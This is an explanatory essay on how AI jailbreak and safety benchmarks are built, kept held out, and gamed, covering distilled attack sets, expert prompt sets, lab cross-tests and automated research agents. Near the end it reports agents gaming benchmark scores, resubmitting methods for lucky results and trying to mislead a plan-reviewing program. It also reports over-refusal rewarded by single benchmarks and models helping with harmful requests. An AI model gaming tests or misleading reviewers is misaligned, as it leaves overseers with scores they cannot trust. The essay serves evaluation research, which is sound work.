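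FAR.AI warns that an attacker refused by one model can try another. If Grok will provide the same help for $58, a $14,000 barrier on Claude doesn't prevent much harm. The barrier matters most when Claude can do something that Grok can't.

Developers can also raise these measures without making a system safer. FAR.AI's estimate multiplies the number of queries by the price of each one, so a company could double the estimated cost of a jailbreak by doubling its prices. Publishing the number of queries as well would show that the jailbreak took just as many queries as before.

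Blocking the techniques on FAR.AI's list is a more respectable way to improve the figure. Timm and colleagues gave the companies an unredacted version of their results before publication so they could fix the weaknesses. Fixing them closes off some real attacks, which is the purpose of a minimum standard. But it also raises the measured cost, even if a new technique would still break the model cheaply. FAR.AI plans to update the list and, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, held some attacks back, which offers some of the same protection as a private test set.

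AISI's times could become less representative in a similar way. Its red team shares the attacks it finds with developers, who then strengthen their systems against them. The same experts may therefore need much longer to break the next model, but a new team with different methods might still break it quickly.

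## How to build harder tests and keep them held out

Security researchers doubt that a fixed list of attacks can stay informative once developers have seen it, while AI companies keep replacing their lists with harder ones. How well replacing them works depends on how quickly testers can produce new attacks and whether they can keep those attacks hidden from the developers being tested.

### Turning attacks into a renewable benchmark

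Adaptive attacks give every model different prompts, which makes the scores hard to compare. A static test gives every model the same prompts but goes out of date. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, tried to combine the advantages of both by running attack programs in advance on a few small models and keeping the prompts that worked. Their procedure goes like this:

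1. Choose some plain harmful requests, called seed goals. They took 200 from HarmBench.
2. Choose a few development models. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.
3. Run several existing attack programs on every seed goal against every development model, and put the resulting prompts in a pool.
4. Count how many development models each prompt in the pool breaks.
5. Use those counts to select a fixed number of prompts, here 500.
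6. Run the selected prompts on evaluation models that played no part in the earlier steps.

The simplest way to select prompts is to keep those that succeeded against the most development models. Another is to go through the seed goals in turn and pick the most successful remaining prompt for each, so that every subject stays covered. A third is to pick one prompt per goal and then fill the remaining places with the most successful prompts left, regardless of goal.

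Zhang and colleagues judged each set by its effectiveness, which is the average attack success rate (ASR) across the ten evaluation models, and its separability, which is the share of the 45 model pairs whose 95% intervals don't overlap.

| Test set | Effectiveness | Pairs of models it separated, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 34 |
| WildJailbreaks (based on jailbreaks that users wrote) | 63.2% | 39 |
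| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 |
| Prompts that broke the most development models | 81.8% | 32 |
| Best prompts for each goal | 73.3% | 38 |
| Combined rule | 80.3% | 34 |

The most effective set of prompts was also the worst in the table at telling models apart. It separated two fewer pairs of models than HarmBench, although its prompts succeeded more than four times as often. Going by the ranks and rates in the paper, at least six of the ten models failed on 90% or more of the set. A test can therefore saturate by being too hard as well as too easy, and the rule that takes the best prompts for each goal is better for choosing between models.

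The prompts carried over well to new models. In a wider trial of 13 evaluation models, including larger, newer and more specialised ones, ten had a higher ASR than the development models' average. The set also didn't seem biased against the developers whose models were used to build it. When the researchers rebuilt it without Llama or Gemma models, the ASR of other models in those families changed by less than two points.

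The researchers write that every evaluation model had an attack success rate above 60%, but one of their tables lists 7.0% for a version of Llama 3 trained with Circuit Breakers. That model ranked as the safest of the ten on the distilled set, yet Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack beat the same defence on every HarmBench request they tried. Prompts that work on several ordinary models can miss the particular weakness of an unusual defence.

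A tester can renew the benchmark by rerunning the procedure, preferably with newer models and attacks. Zhang and colleagues built a replacement with none of the original prompts. The two sets ranked the ten models similarly, with 41 of the 45 pairs in the same order, a correlation of 0.822.

This is good evidence that the ranking is stable for models that have seen neither set. The researchers didn't test what happens after a developer trains on the first set. That training might make the replacement easy too, because both sets came from the same seed goals and attack programs. If it did, the tester would need new kinds of attack, which are much harder to get than new prompts. AutoDojo avoids some of this problem by writing new attacks for each defence, but then every system is tested on different attacks.

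The distilled set also includes no harmless prompts, so it can't detect over-refusal.

### Expert-written prompts with a private part

Scale AI's *Fortress* contains over 1,010 human-written harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and 500 of them are public. Experienced red-teamers developed the prompts against a mix of leading models so that the set would not be unusually hard for one company's model.

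Each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it. Each harmful prompt also has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains information that someone could act on. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer is used. A response that gets a "yes" on two of five questions has a risk score of 40%, so the average risk score measures how much harmful detail a model gives, not its attack success rate (ASR).

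Including the harmless partner prompts can change which model looks best. In the original ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, at 13.0%, but it refused 21.1% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3 scored 16.0% and refused 7.4%. The margins of error on the risk scores are over two points each way, so Scale AI ranked the two models joint first. Most users would probably prefer o3. DeepSeek R1 refused almost none of the harmless prompts but had a risk score of 74.4%. Scale AI later added more models, and the lowest risk score is now 8.2%, so the set can still measure improvement.

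Scale AI combines the public and private prompts into one score. Publishing separate scores would let readers check directly for overfitting, since developers can train only on the public prompts. With margins like those Scale AI reports, a model that scored three to five points higher on the public prompts would stand out.

Another concern is that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both judges and ranked models. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the bottom, so it can't have gained much, but a small advantage for o3 is harder to rule out. The prompts are also single messages, so the test leaves out attacks that develop over a conversation.

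*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) adapts the same design to South Korea, with 1,235 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts. It varies the language separately from the setting, so researchers can tell whether a safeguard fails because a request is in Korean or because it concerns Korea. A new version like this takes more work to build than another 1,000 English prompts, but it can reveal distribution shift that those prompts would miss.

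### Prompts that an outside body holds

A developer can't quietly run 20 checkpoints on a private test if someone else holds it. For the benchmark presented in *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025), MLCommons grades models on prompts it keeps private and releases a similar set for practice.

The practice prompts help developers, but they also show what the official test is like. A large gap between a model's practice and official scores would be a sign of overfitting. A small gap would show only that the model can handle new prompts of a familiar kind, not how it responds to a kind of attack that appears in neither set.

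Tests held by outside groups also vary in how independent they are from model developers. The paper's contributors include staff from Meta and Google DeepMind, both of which build language models. Their expertise probably improves the test, but its independence depends on who can see the private prompts.

### Real failures and public contests

Some of the most realistic test items come from past failures. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around conversations resembling real ones that its models had handled badly. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests of the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no solution within the rules.

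A test built from a real incident is realistic, but it can be built only after the failure has happened. By the time the test is ready, the developer has also studied the failure and probably trained against it. A good score is then useful for showing that the old fault hasn't come back, but it is weak evidence about faults nobody has seen yet.

Public contests can find new attacks sooner, and in Gray Swan's contests a good share of the attacks also worked on other models. But a fixed test set built from the winning attacks would favour models that were not in the contest. Suppose a contest finds 100 attacks on each of ten equally safe models, and each attack works on any other model 30% of the time. Each of the ten fails on all 100 attacks found on it and on 270 of the other 900, or 37% altogether. A new, equally safe model fails on only 30%. The tester can remove this bias by scoring each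 model only on attacks found on other models.

### Laboratories testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Neither company could have tuned its models to the other's private tests. Both relaxed some of their external filters, so the results apply to the models and not the finished products.

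*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An automated auditor based on Claude held thousands of long simulated conversations with the models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests when their standing instructions encouraged it, and in most of these cases a direct request was enough.

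GPT-4o had given safe responses 99% of the time on OpenAI's own Standard set. That doesn't contradict the result with permissive instructions, because the tests are different. But developers who build products on OpenAI's models can write such instructions too, and a buyer who had seen only the 99% score wouldn't have known about the problem.

Bowman and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute scores, which depend on a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts. They trust clear differences between models more. The judge was Claude Opus 4, one of the models under test. It didn't see which model it was judging unless the model named itself. It rated o3 about as well as Anthropic's models or better, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own developer much.

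Some of the tests in the other half were more familiar to Anthropic than the arrangement suggests. The main jailbreak test that OpenAI (2025) ran on Claude was based on StrongREJECT, which is public, and used 60 questions with about 20 variations each. In another test, OpenAI replayed on Claude prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3, as one would expect from prompts selected that way. A test of whether models would reveal a password was already saturated, with perfect scores for o3 and both Claude models.

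The judge that graded the responses was a bigger problem than the prompts. On the main jailbreak test, the two Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models, but OpenAI's staff read many of the supposed failures and concluded that judge errors explained most of the gap. The judge tended to make mistakes when a model redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it, and these errors were more common for Claude. For example, it passed a flat refusal to help a landlord discriminate but failed a response that gave only lawful advice on screening tenants. A company that has checked its judge mainly on its own models may not notice that the judge misgrades refusals in another company's style.

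The exchange will be harder to repeat with the same tests because each company has now published descriptions and examples of what it looks for, and Anthropic has been releasing some of its testing tools publicly. New exchanges would need new scenarios, although Bowman and colleagues point out that there are far more possible scenarios than one team could explore.

### What zero failures in 300 prompts means

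Suppose a model gets through a held-out test of 300 prompts without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a model passes all 300 prompts in a test, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

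The limit a test can place on the failure rate depends on how many of its prompts are independent. AdvBench has 520 requests, but only 207 are left after removing near-duplicates. A perfect score would therefore support a limit of about 1.4%, rather than the 0.6% that 520 independent requests would support. Shared attack families can raise the limit much more. If the 300 prompts come from ten families, and each family either works on the model or doesn't, the tester has only ten independent results. With zero failures in ten, up to about 26% of such families could still work.

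The judge also has to catch the failures. If it misses 24% of them, as FAR.AI's judge did, the limit for 300 independent prompts rises from 1% to about 1.3%.

Even then, the limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, not to prompts an attacker chooses because they are likely to work.

### A protocol for held-out tests

A tester can guard against most of these problems with the following steps.

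1. Divide the material into a development set and a final set, with no request and no attack family in both. Splitting only by item isn't enough. Fomin's classifiers did almost perfectly on new prompts from familiar datasets, but much worse when a whole dataset was new.

2. Limit the number of times anyone can run the final set, and log every run, including the abandoned ones. Otherwise a developer can pick the luckiest of several versions, and readers can allow for this only if they know how many she tried.

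3. Run the older models again on the finished set, with the same judge, settings and number of tries. As OpenAI's retest of GPT-5.5 showed, a figure copied from an earlier report may not be comparable.

4. Add fresh items of the same kind as the development set, and run an older reference model on both. This helps to separate overfitting from the effect of new attack families.

5. Pair the harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their subject and style, including any indirect wording, and report both results.

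6. Have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for every model, including responses that the judge called safe. Checking only the flagged responses would find false alarms but not missed failures.

7. Report intervals that treat near-duplicates and attacks from one family as related. For a comparison between two models, use a paired test, as OpenAI did.

8. Retire the final set after a fixed number of runs or a fixed date. Publish the items with the responses and the judge's decisions, apart from anything too dangerous to release, and write a new set.

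The protocol is expensive, and splitting by family requires testers to decide what counts as a family. Two attacks that look different to a person may exploit the same weakness. The final set is also static, so testers still need an adaptive attack to support any claim about a determined attacker.

### When AI systems do the optimising

Limits on the number of runs matter more when software can try a new safety method every half hour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for methods to address ten problems, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small open model, trying them and sharing their results.

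The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if even one score fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by working only on the easiest benchmark.

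The agents knew which benchmarks counted and how the untrained model scored on them, but they never saw the test items. A separate program ran the tests and returned only overall scores. Each problem also had a held-out benchmark that the agents weren't told about, with its data stored under a user account they couldn't read. For jailbreaks, the agents tried to improve scores on HarmBench and two collections of attacks from JailbreakBench, and the held-out benchmark was StrongREJECT. All of these sets are public and the agents could search the web, so keeping the test data out of their work also depended on a monitor that checked their code and rejected any use of benchmark data.

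According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they were optimising. The gains carried over at least in part, since the best-scoring method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out results to choose among the leading methods, so those benchmarks were no longer held out for the chosen methods. They ran a further test with Petri, a program in which one model invents scenarios and talks with the model being tested. They did not use the Petri results to select any method, and the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length.

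This is some of the best evidence that optimising for benchmarks can produce real gains, but using several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. In a separate run on prompt injection, the agents had only one benchmark to improve. They closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but on two benchmarks they hadn't seen, they gained 2.0% on one and lost 11.9% on the other.

The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams of eight agents a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but on average the winning methods had almost no effect on the others. The individual benchmarks also rewarded over-refusal. Methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

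More optimisation didn't always help, even with several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues took methods from different points on two of the leaderboards and tested them with Petri, which rates harmful behaviour from 1 to 10:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
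| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. This looks like the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation stops helping but does no harm. Four methods per problem are too few to be sure, and Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as a limit on how much safe behaviour a small model can learn in half an hour.

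A monitor also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, which is the same selection effect that makes the best of 20 identical checkpoints look safer. Others wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The monitor was the same model as the agents and could read their reasoning. Anthropic warns that it might not catch cheating by future models, which may reveal less about what they are doing.

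Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is fairer, because the agents could only work on problems that already had benchmarks. None of the trained models faced an adaptive attack, in which an attacker searches repeatedly for a weakness in that particular model, so the study doesn't show whether the gains would persist under one.

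The final experiment gives weaker evidence of a lasting gain. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. A fair comparison would need an audit that played no part in developing either model.

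*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the larger risk that agents' research may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Chen and colleagues argue that their own set-up is safer because it uses fixed tests to judge what works. That helps with errors in the methods, but errors in the tests would directly affect the results, and agents that try hundreds of methods are good at finding flaws in the tests.

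### Secrecy and outside checking

Keeping a test secret stops critics as well as developers from examining it. Golchin and Wetter could count the duplicates in AdvBench because anyone can download it. OpenAI found its judge's errors by reading individual responses. If a private test has similar faults, people who see only its scores can't discover them.

Publishing part of a test is a reasonable compromise, as long as the test's owner reports a separate score for each part. Outsiders can check whether the public prompts are realistic. If models that predate the test do equally well on both parts, the private prompts are probably about as hard as the public ones.

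A tester can also delay publishing her prompts. Before the first run, she could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single prompt. When she later releases the prompts, anyone can confirm that they are the ones she used. Prompts or responses that would help someone build a weapon shouldn't be released even later, so a government institute or another trusted inspector would have to read them in private and report on their quality.

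Keeping a test secret is also hard. Anyone who tests a closed model over the internet sends the prompts to the developer's servers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other. The developer can promise not to keep or study the prompts, but the tester usually cannot verify that it does so.

Testers could also follow Kerckhoffs's advice on ciphers and not rely on a secret design. With a procedure like Jailbreak Distillation, they could publish the attack programs and the selection rule but keep the latest prompts private. Critics could then examine how the test works. A developer could run the same procedure and train on the results, but she would have to protect her model against whole families of attack rather than a fixed list of prompts.
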